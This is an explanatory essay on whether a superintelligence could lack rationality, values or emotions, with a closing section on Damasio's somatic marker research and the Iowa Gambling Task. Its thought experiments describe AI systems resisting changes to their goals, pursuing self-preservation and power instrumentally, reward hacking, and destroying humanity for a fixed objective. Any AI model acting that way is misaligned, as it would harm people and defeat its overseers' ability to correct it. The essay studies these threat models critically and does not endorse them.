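# Could a Superintelligence Lack Rationality, Values or Emotions?

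## What does the question mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers disagree about whether such an intellect could lack rationality, values or emotions.

The disagreement starts from a puzzling feature of many scenarios that worry people, in which a machine is clever enough to outwit everyone but apparently too foolish to see that nobody wanted what it did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a climate-control system whose job is to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and which decides to reduce the human population to zero. Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, discusses this example in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019). She finds it hard to believe because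 she thinks general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. This puzzle is called the "singularity paradox", which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, trace to Roman Yampolskiy, who observed that people fear superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.

Whether there is a real contradiction here depends on what "intelligent", "rational", "values", "emotions" and "could" mean, and writers use each of these words in more than one way.

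### The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He chose paperclips because they are arbitrary. The machine's programmers mean well but make a mistake in designing its goals. Without any malice, it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its aim.

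In the same paper, Bostrom defines superintelligence to include general wisdom and social skills, so he did not picture this machine as an idiot savant. He also argues that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. Presumably, then, the paperclip maximiser could write a better book of moral philosophy than any person has and still go on making paperclips.

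This machine's final goal is paperclips, which it pursues for their own sake. Iron ore, electricity and its own survival are instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to paperclips. An observer could easily confuse the two, because a machine that guards its power supply to make paperclips looks much like one that values survival for its own sake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) notes that agents with very different final goals will often share instrumental ones, because more resources help with almost any project.

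Bostrom later turned the picture into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, and a point can have any position on one whatever its position on the other. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom puts intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He claims that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

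The answer depends largely on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to any goal. Researchers also have a formal definition, which rates an agent by how well it achieves goals across many environments. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), in a commentary on Bostrom's book, points out that we tend to expect intelligent people to be wise and benevolent, but if intelligence is only means-end reasoning, it doesn't guarantee either trait.

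General intelligence is the ability to perform well across a wide range of tasks and situations, as people do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides these into ten areas such as reasoning, memory and general knowledge. Müller and Cannon think the difference between general and instrumental intelligence matters a great deal. Instrumental intelligence takes a goal as given, whereas people can ask whether a goal is worth having, and one might expect a generally intelligent machine to do the same.

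*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis more weakly, as the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This claim is easier to defend than Bostrom's. If no highly intelligent machine could care only about paperclips, that would count against Bostrom's version, but the weaker one could still be true because many other unwelcome goals might remain possible.

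### Two meanings of "intelligent along one dimension"

A common complaint about the paperclip maximiser is that it is intelligent along only one dimension. The phrase could describe two quite different machines.

One is a machine that is excellent at a few tasks and poor at others, such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bostrom says it was not a superintelligence, because it was smart only at chess. Current AI systems are far broader but still uneven, which researchers call the "jagged frontier". In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from the same companies now do breakthrough-level mathematics. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but when the researchers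 required correct answers to four closely related questions, four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. The contrast with people should be read cautiously, because the team deliberately built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, and individual human testers with pen and paper scored 90.8% on the original questions, before the team made variants of them.

The other machine is good at everything, including reading people, but has no humanlike aims or feelings. Bostrom means this kind of machine when he writes that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives" and "may not have humanlike psyches". A miscounted coffee mug is evidence that a machine's abilities are uneven, but it is little evidence of what a machine without such gaps would want. The two descriptions can overlap. Bostrom allows that an artificial intellect might avoid some human errors while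 making others that "not even the most hapless human would make".

A framework from Google DeepMind helps to keep them apart. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. It separates these from a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, and counts alignment with human values as a propensity. A jagged machine scores badly on some faculties, while the paperclip maximiser would score well on all ten but have alarming propensities. Mitchell, in effect, doubts that full marks on the faculties would leave a machine's propensities unconstrained. The two categories overlap somewhat even in the framework, since social cognition includes responding "appropriately" in social situations.

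### What might be missing

"Rationality" is used less consistently than "values" or "emotions". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. Two senses of the word matter here.

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps at all. We can see that taking no steps is irrational without having an opinion on whether smoking is bad.

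Substantive rationality is responding to reasons, including reasons about which goals are worth having. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of a person who gambles their life savings on a horse race. The gambler's beliefs and intentions may be coherent, but when we call the bet irrational, we mean that there were strong reasons against it. Some philosophers prefer not to use the word "rationality" for this, and say only that the gambler ought not to have made the bet.

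The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who could be rational in one sense and irrational in the other. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since his planning could be impeccable. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser is very good at getting paperclips, and whether it is also irrational depends on whether there are reasons against wanting nothing else. Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

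"Lacking values" can mean at least three things. First, a machine might have no goals. According to Everitt and colleagues, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that highly capable AI need not be an agent that plans towards a goal. The paperclip maximiser does have a goal, so it has values in this minimal sense. Second, a machine might fail to understand what people value. Third, it might understand those values but not share them, like a con man who knows what his victim cares about.

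Russell's climate system could go wrong in either of the last two ways. It might not understand that its makers want to survive, or it might understand this and give it no weight. "Foolish" fairly describes a failure to understand, but it is much less clear that it describes a failure to care. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to arguments that rely on misunderstanding, on the ground that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or of human instructions. That objection leaves open how a superintelligence would act if it understood them well.

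For emotions, the main distinction is between what an emotion does and how it feels. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares their body to act, and it also feels like something. A functional emotion is an internal state that has the effects of an emotion, such as steering attention and choice, whether or not anyone feels anything. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported states of roughly this kind in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol, a pattern of activity linked to the concept "afraid" grew stronger as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels. Anthropic draws no conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

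The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, agree that conscious feeling is not the test, but they apply a stricter functional one, on which emotions must interpret situations and then reorganise a whole system's processing in response. They think the patterns in Claude change what the model writes without any such reorganisation, and look more like learned representations of emotion concepts. So people can agree to set feeling aside and still disagree about whether a given machine has emotions.

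Emotions and values are also separate questions. A paperclip maximiser might have a state that works just like fear but is triggered by a shortage of wire.

### Possible, feasible or likely

The word "could" is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks that intelligence can exist without human values may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that the combination is possible, meaning that it involves no contradiction. A mile-high tower of playing cards is possible, though nobody will ever build one. A stronger claim is that the combination is feasible, meaning that people could build it in practice. A house without a kitchen is feasible, though hardly anyone wants one. The strongest claim is that the combination is likely, meaning that we should expect it given how developers actually train AI systems. Anything likely is also feasible, and anything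 feasible is also possible, but something can be possible without being feasible, or feasible without being likely.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility, as Bostrom says in a footnote. He adds that it does not follow that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Elsewhere in the paper, he claims that an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This claim about feasibility may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

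Much of the disagreement over the thesis comes from people answering different versions of the question. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios of AI systems with dangerous goals "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that the two evolved together in living things, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Yet it presents the thesis as a claim about what an agent could do "in theory". How minds evolved may be good evidence about which minds are likely, but it does not by itself show that a different sort of mind is impossible.

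People who fear superintelligence can make the opposite mistake and treat a mere possibility as a forecast. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* avoids this by concluding only that, if most final goals would lead an agent to seek power, then before releasing a very capable system we should not be extremely confident that it won't. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* responds to stronger versions of the worry. It grants that trained systems sometimes carry a slightly wrong goal into new surroundings, but finds no existing case that comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would need. That objection could be right even if the orthogonality thesis is entirely true, so restating the thesis would not answer it.

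Mitchell's objection is different because, like Bostrom's claim, it concerns what is possible. If general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, then a generally intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, not just improbable or hard to build. Mitchell admits that she cannot prove it.

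## Why do some researchers hold that intelligence cannot be separated from values and emotions?

In her 2019 essay, Melanie Mitchell describes human intelligence as "a strongly integrated system", in which reasoning is hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. Writers on superintelligence often imagine a machine that keeps only the reasoning, so it never gets tired or upset and has none of our irrational biases. Mitchell suspects that the traits they remove are useful. Human intelligence evolved largely to let us live in groups, and she thinks emotions and biases may be what make us competent at life in general, rather than brilliant at one or two things. Embarrassment, for instance, is unpleasant and sometimes makes people behave absurdly, but it also teaches them quickly what others will tolerate.

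Mitchell also expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals much as people do, through life in human society and culture. A child's aims change as the child learns to talk, makes friends and finds out what other people admire. Bostrom and Russell, by contrast, write as though engineers could build a clever machine and then put an objective into it. Mitchell thinks that common sense, values and social judgement would restrain the machine in pursuing any one objective, so she finds Russell's murderous climate-control system implausible.

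Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four mistakes that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. One is to suppose that intelligence is all in the brain. In response to Bostrom and Russell, she writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our thinking and our objectives.

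The inseparability claim, that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and emotions broadly like ours, is a conjecture even for Mitchell, its best-known defender. A lack of evidence that intelligence can be separated from these things does not show that it can't be. Mitchell wrote in 2019 that she could not prove her view, and she ends the 2021 paper with a list of open questions, including how far emotions, biases, objectives and the body can be disentangled from the rest of human cognition.

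### Will a thinking computer be able to add fast?

In the 2019 essay, Mitchell borrows the question of whether a thinking computer could add fast from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter's answer was "perhaps not", even though ordinary computers add fast. Our neurons carry out elaborate calculations all the time, but we can't load numbers into them to add up a grocery bill, because the conscious person exists at a higher level and has no access to them. Hofstadter thought this was lucky, because access would leave us "addle-brained". A thinking computer might likewise find long division tedious, even though its circuits do billions of sums a second.

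Language models partly support his view. Running one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, yet early chatbots regularly got long multiplication wrong. But a model can easily get around this barrier by writing a short program or using a calculator, which gives the answer almost at once.

Mitchell thinks people imagine a superintelligence with all the flexibility of a human mind and all the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. Hofstadter gives a reason to doubt that a mind inherits the properties of its hardware. But doubts about programmability do not obviously make the future safer. If engineers cannot program a thinking machine's goals directly, they will struggle to give it the goal of making paperclips, but they will also struggle to give it goals that match ours, which is what worries Russell. Mitchell's claim that a machine's objectives will not be easily "inserted"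 or "aligned" therefore supports part of his argument. Her reassurance has to come from the claim that goals formed in human society will be reasonably humane.

### From human minds to all minds

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. In people, general intelligence is closely bound up with common sense, emotions, values and biases.
2. People would be less generally intelligent without these qualities.
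3. Whatever makes these qualities necessary for general intelligence in people also makes them necessary in any other mind.
4. So any generally intelligent machine would have common sense, emotions and values broadly like ours.
5. A machine with those qualities would not pursue a single objective at everyone's expense.
6. So no generally intelligent machine would behave like the paperclip maximiser.

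Premises 1 and 2 are about human beings, and scientists can test them, for instance by studying people whose brain injuries have dulled their emotions. Premise 3 is about every possible mind, and research on humans could not establish it alone, because humans are only one species. Someone who knew only birds might wrongly conclude that all flight requires feathers. Other animals provide only limited further evidence, because natural selection shaped them too. If they also combine intelligence with emotion, their shared history with us could explain it.

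Bostrom also has a small sample, since he can't point to a superintelligence with strange goals. But he claims only that one could exist. To show that none could, Mitchell needs a reason that applies to any mind. The best such reason would be that every intelligent system has to solve some problem that only emotions or values can solve.

A more modest argument extends the claim about people to only some machines. Mitchell says that general intelligence can't be isolated from our apparent shortcomings, either in humans or in "machines that operate in our human world". Such machines will have to learn from people and deal with them, so they may pick up humanlike values. This is more plausible than a claim about every possible mind, and it may matter more in practice. However, it is only a claim about what is likely, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because a machine that became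 intelligent in some other way could be an exception.

Premise 5 is doubtful even if the earlier premises are true, because an AI could have humanlike emotions and still be very dangerous. Many tyrants have had common sense, strong emotions and a firm sense of self, and emotions such as envy and resentment give people harmful goals. A machine with all these human traits might be more dangerous in charge of a power station than a machine with none of them. Mitchell could fairly reply that no sane person would destroy the world for paperclips, but people have done terrible things for glory or revenge with only human abilities.

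### Bodies, emotions and thinking

Researchers in embodied cognition hold that thought depends on perception, action and emotion, and that the brain and body think together. They reject the picture of the mind as a kind of computer, in which the senses supply the input, the brain processes it and the body carries out the result. Psychologists commonly held this picture for much of the twentieth century, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed that a system that manipulates symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything it needs for general intelligence.

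Mitchell draws on several kinds of evidence for this view. Neuroscientists have found rich connections between the brain regions that control thought and those that control sensing and movement. Abstract thinking also seems to reuse the brain's "maps" of the body and its surroundings. Linguists point to physical metaphors in everyday speech, such as prices rising, people grasping an argument and a friendship cooling. The roboticist Hans Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older, mostly unconscious skills support it.

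This is good evidence that human thinking and the human body are closely connected, but weaker evidence that thinking would fail without the body. People with severe paralysis continue to think well, although a defender of embodied cognition can answer that most of them formed their concepts before they were paralyzed.

The evidence also has little bearing on machines, and if perception and action are what matter, some machines already have them. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to earn a high score, observes its surroundings, acts on them and adjusts to the result. Mitchell acknowledges that robots and self-driving cars have a physical presence, but thinks their interactions with the world are too limited to matter much. Richer interactions might well make a machine more capable, but it is harder to see why they would give it humanlike values, since learning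 to navigate a warehouse teaches a robot about the warehouse's layout rather than about human values.

Mathematics can partly test the claim that intelligence needs a body. In an interview for Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell mentions a book in which George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argue that having a body is important for understanding mathematics. She and the mathematician Steven Strogatz also discuss how an AI system solved the unit distance problem, in which Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The system has no body, but it found its answer by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way, which Mitchell considers creative. It may have borrowed concepts that people with bodies had formed and written down, but in that case a machine can get the intellectual benefits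 of a body without having one.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, argued in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that emotions are ways of thinking rather than something separate that interferes with thought. He pictured the mind as a large collection of resources, with each emotional state turning some on and others off. Anger makes a person quicker and more forceful but less cautious, and infatuation makes them less likely to notice the other person's faults. In Minsky's view, a mind with only one way of thinking would be stuck whenever that way failed.

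Minsky's reason for linking intelligence to emotions could apply to any mind, because any mind can get stuck. However, it supports only functional emotions, which need not resemble ours. For example, a paperclip maximiser that feared a shortage of wire would fit his theory well.

### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, makes a more detailed argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He starts from organisms' need to stay alive. An animal that relied on natural selection to correct its behavior could die from its first mistake, so animals have evolved internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it does harm. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms "vicarious selectors". Humans have a vast number of them, from pain to the sense of fairness,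 and they often conflict. Heylighen thinks no single utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) could replace them.

These selectors also determine what an animal notices, which Heylighen connects to a classic difficulty in AI called the frame problem. Nobody can consider everything that might be relevant to a decision. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Ordinary life does not even have a fixed list of moves. A mind has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen argues that its values determine what it ignores, so an intelligence without values would be overwhelmed.

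He thinks the paperclip maximiser would be overwhelmed too. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, nesting birds, sunspots and endless other things, and then work out how all its precautions affected one another.

The frame problem does face every mind, so this argument has the form that premise 3 requires, but its use of the word "values" is a problem. A chess program cannot examine 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences either, so it estimates how promising positions are and ignores most of the sequences. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to make such estimates by playing against itself, given only the rules and the results. Its estimates help it find what is relevant, but they all serve the single goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser would likewise need many rough judgements about what mattered, but they could all be about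 what mattered for paperclips. Like human factory owners, it would not need a complete list of obstacles.

Heylighen replies that shortcuts of this kind usually depend on the problem; chess strategies, for example, are no use elsewhere. This gives reason to doubt that one simple goal could guide a machine through all of ordinary life. It makes a superintelligent paperclip maximiser look harder to build, but does not show that it is impossible.

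Heylighen makes a separate argument about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models learn from human writing which words plausibly come next, and because human values shaped that writing, the plausible continuations are usually decent. If someone asked a model to design a system for maximising paperclip production, he puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero. This argument supports the modest version of premise 3, since it concerns what a particular kind of training tends to produce. Heylighen recognises that developers who forced a model to maximise one measure would encourage reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way they did not intend. The protection therefore depends partly on how developers train a model after it has learned from human writing.

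Heylighen disagrees with Mitchell about emotions. He thinks feelings require a living body that can be harmed, and that even a robot body would not be enough, because a robot does not have to maintain the constant chemical activity that keeps an animal alive. He concludes that language models have no feelings or drives of their own, but credits them with "remarkable intelligence". If he is right, intelligence requires some kind of values but not feelings, and premise 4 is partly false. Mitchell's claim might still hold in a weaker form that requires only functional emotions, such as the states that Anthropic reported in Claude.

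### Were Mitchell and Russell arguing about a word?

Mitchell and Russell debated in February 2021 on the Munk Debates, a Canadian podcast. Russell defended the motion that trying to build "true AI" is one of today's great threats to humanity's existence, and Mitchell opposed it (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, Russell compared AI developers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food and family. A system with a fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks on a web page, similarly ignores the rest of the world. Mitchell answered that superintelligence was too far away to be a short-term risk. She was more concerned about surveillance and about biased or untrustworthy systems.

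*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, by independent researcher Alex Flint, describes how Russell and Mitchell disagreed about intelligence. Mitchell said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue helpful or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good".

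Flint thought Russell and Mitchell were using the word "intelligence" for two different things. For Russell, an intelligent system can flexibly influence the future in the service of many different goals. Flint took Mitchell to mean something closer to friendliness, like the understanding that a dog or horse forms with a person. Ordinary English allows both uses. We might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursued one rigid goal very effectively, even if we could see it was powerful. Flint concluded that Russell and Mitchell did not really disagree about what powerful machines might do.

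We can test whether Mitchell's claim is only about the word "intelligent" by dropping the word and asking whether a machine could out-plan humanity in almost every domain while caring about nothing except paperclips. If she were only making a point about language, she could say yes and add that such a machine would not deserve to be called intelligent. But a machine that can outwit everyone is dangerous whatever we call it.

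But her writings suggest she would say no. She thinks emotions and biases may be what make people generally capable, and that without them we might be "narrow savants". This implies a machine without anything similar would perform worse, perhaps by misjudging people or misreading unfamiliar situations. Russell does not expect this handicap. Their disagreement is therefore at least partly about what machines could do, and Flint's diagnosis is too generous to both of them.

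He makes a stronger case about "common sense", which can mean understanding what people want or being motivated by it. In a 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell recalls learning to program on a computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". If she typed it after an error, the computer guessed what she had intended, and it was right surprisingly often. A superintelligence would presumably guess far better. However, a commenter on Flint's post noted that a machine could understand its instructions this way without correcting the goals it had acquired in training. Similarly, people often know what their parents hoped they would want but want something else.

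### Mitchell's forecast and the AI of 2026

In 2019, Mitchell predicted that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". That now looks much too long. Four researchers from philosophy, computer science and linguistics argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent systems already exist, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Mitchell does not go that far, but she told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that she "never would've dreamed" how much developers have achieved by training models on human language and images.

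Her argument does not logically depend on the forecast, because whether intelligence can be separated from emotion does not settle how soon general intelligence will arrive in machines. But both assume that general intelligence requires a body, emotions and a life among other people. If it does, training a network mainly on text should not get very far. It has got very far, which is some evidence against this view. How strong the evidence is depends on whether today's systems are generally intelligent and whether they lack values and emotions, and people who agree about the facts still disagree about both. Someone who thinks the systems are generally intelligent and have nothing like emotions has to give up the inseparability claim, at least for emotions.

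Mitchell avoids this conclusion by denying that the systems have humanlike general intelligence. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she still doubts that intelligence can be separated from "the messy world of bodies, emotions, and caring". She writes that language models have no body, sense of self or desires of their own, and connects this with their strange mistakes. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. All the models tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

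Mistakes of this kind show that the models did not solve the problems as a careful person would, but they do not show that a lack of emotion was the cause. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis may have learned that every number in a school arithmetic problem usually matters, and better training could correct that without giving it a body or feelings. But if Mitchell's explanation is right, machines without bodies or drives should keep performing unevenly however much developers train them. That prediction is useful because it could turn out to be false, but the uneven results of *Humanity's First Exam* do not show which explanation is right.

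Redefining general intelligence whenever a machine does something new is a bad way to defend the claim that intelligence cannot be separated from values and emotions. Mitchell prefers a broad definition for other reasons. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks", and the institute's examples include learning from other people and acting in the physical world. But if the definition also includes caring about others, a generally intelligent machine would care about others by definition, and we would learn nothing about what a very capable machine would do.

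Mitchell has not withdrawn her argument, and in the Quanta interview she offers no new date for general AI, but her emphasis has changed. Before another Munk debate in 2023, she told The Hub that AI systems "have no desires" and are tools, and she did not think they could have the kind of knowledge that people get from experience. By 2026 she was discussing AI as an alien kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from us but can still do creative mathematics. This is harder to reconcile with her 2019 suggestion that intelligence without humanlike limitations may be a myth. A very capable alien intelligence that does not care about people is close to what Bostrom described, although the systems Mitchell has in mind are still much more uneven in ability than his.

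## Does human reasoning depend on emotion?

Mitchell's argument starts from the claim that people would be less intelligent without their emotions. The best-known evidence for this comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain.

*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients who had been intelligent, creative and successful before their injuries, and who still got normal scores on IQ tests afterwards. Their language, memory, attention and logic were also normal. But they had trouble planning a day's work or the years ahead, and they chose unsuitable friends, partners and activities. Their decisions often lost them money and social standing. In the laboratory they could still draw on what they had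 learned about social life, so ignorance could not explain these choices.

Damasio noticed that they also showed and felt little emotion in situations that would normally provoke it. He found no other impairment serious enough to explain their decisions, so he proposed that the loss of emotion was part of the cause.

### Somatic markers

Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis, after the Greek word for body. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming friend who never paid it back. Her brain stores the facts of the episode, and her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and how she felt. Years later, a charming colleague asks her for a loan. She remembers what happened, and at about the same time the link triggers something like the old emotion, through regions such as the amygdala. Her stomach tightens. This bodily state is the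 somatic marker, and it marks the loan as a bad idea before she has worked out the likely consequences. She may consciously treat the feeling as a warning, or it may put her off the loan without her noticing it.

Damasio thinks emotion assists reasoning. Decisions about work, money or relationships often involve too many options and too much uncertainty to think through every outcome. Markers quickly rule out some options and recommend others, leaving a few to compare carefully. Without markers, Damasio argues, the options all look much the same, so a person either relies on logic alone, which is slow and may ignore past experience, or chooses on impulse. This biological account resembles Heylighen's argument that a mind without values would be overwhelmed by everything it might consider.

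### The Iowa Gambling Task

The patients' difficulties were obvious in daily life, but standard tests did not detect them. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa invented a card game that did. Each player gets four decks of cards and a $2,000 loan of play money. The goal is to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the players don't know this beforehand.

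| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look generous but lose money in the long run, since ten cards from either win $1,000 and cost $1,250. Ten cards from deck C or D win only $500 but cost just $250. Players cannot see this schedule and can hardly calculate it as they go. People with superior memories and IQs could not give the net result for each deck when the researchers asked them to think aloud and keep track of the penalties.

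Damasio's group compared 44 healthy people with six patients. The healthy players tried all four decks, gradually came to prefer C and D, and stuck with them from about halfway through. The patients kept choosing mostly from A and B, lost their whole loan and had to borrow more. The researchers tested whether the patients simply found large wins irresistible by making another version of the game, in which the penalties came up front and the rewards were unpredictable. The patients played that version badly too, so Damasio concluded that they were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

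The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a common sign of emotional arousal. As the game went on, healthy players began to sweat in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and these responses grew stronger. The patients did not sweat in anticipation, although they reacted normally after losing money. In another experiment, they responded normally to loud noises but not to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters. The patients still had some emotional reactions, but they seemed to lack emotional responses to complicated situations and to events that had not happened yet.

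### Criticisms of the gambling task

In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players chose the good decks before they knew which decks were good. This suggested that the body could detect a bad bet before the conscious mind did. To test what players knew, the researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, and asked them to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

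Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such vague questions had missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. They also judged each student's choices against the cards that student had seen, because decks A and B pay best early in the game. Each time they asked, most students identified one of the two best decks as the best, and students tended to do this more reliably than they chose those decks in the game. Almost everyone who chose well could estimate wins and losses accurately enough to justify the choice.

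Maia and McClelland acknowledge that unconscious markers might still have influenced the students, since people do not always act on what they know. According to *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), Bechara and Damasio replied that markers can be conscious as well as unconscious. This reply is fair, because Damasio had said the same in 1996, but it gives up the most striking evidence for the hypothesis. If players know which decks are better, we do not need a bodily signal to explain how they find them.

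The sweating could also be a reaction to knowledge that players already have, or to uncertainty. In the original game the bad decks also have the most variable results, so a player may sweat before choosing one because the outcome is hard to predict. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who rearranged the decks so that the good ones were more variable. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. Damasio's group suggested that the sweat now reflected pleasant anticipation. That is possible, but then sweat alone cannot mark an option as good or bad, and the brain would need another bodily signal to distinguish excitement from dread. Maia and McClelland note that the group had not produced evidence of such a signal.

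Another criticism is that healthy players may be less far-sighted than Damasio assumed. Deck C has as many penalties as deck A, but its typical $50 penalty only cancels the $50 win on the same card, so players rarely feel that they have lost. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, changed the amounts so that five in every ten cards from deck C produced a visible loss, though the deck still made $250 overall. The 48 students who played the game twice preferred decks B and D, which win nine times out of ten, and whether a deck made money in the long run had no significant effect on their choices. After 200 cards, the researchers asked the students how they would divide another 200, and they still preferred B and D, even though one in every ten cards from deck B now cost them $2,050.

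The altered amounts don't explain this result. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which participants in 13 of 17 studies chose deck B as often as deck D. People with intact brains and ordinary emotions often favour a deck that loses them money overall, as long as the losses are rare. Emotion may well be guiding these players, since frequent wins are pleasant. If so, it is guiding them badly, which somewhat weakens the contrast between sensible healthy players and reckless patients.

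Finally, the patients may have trouble unlearning. Deck B starts with a long run of wins before its first huge loss, so a player has to abandon a choice that has worked well. Maia and McClelland describe a simpler task in which patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the researchers reversed the rule, the patients could say that it had changed, but they kept responding in the old way.

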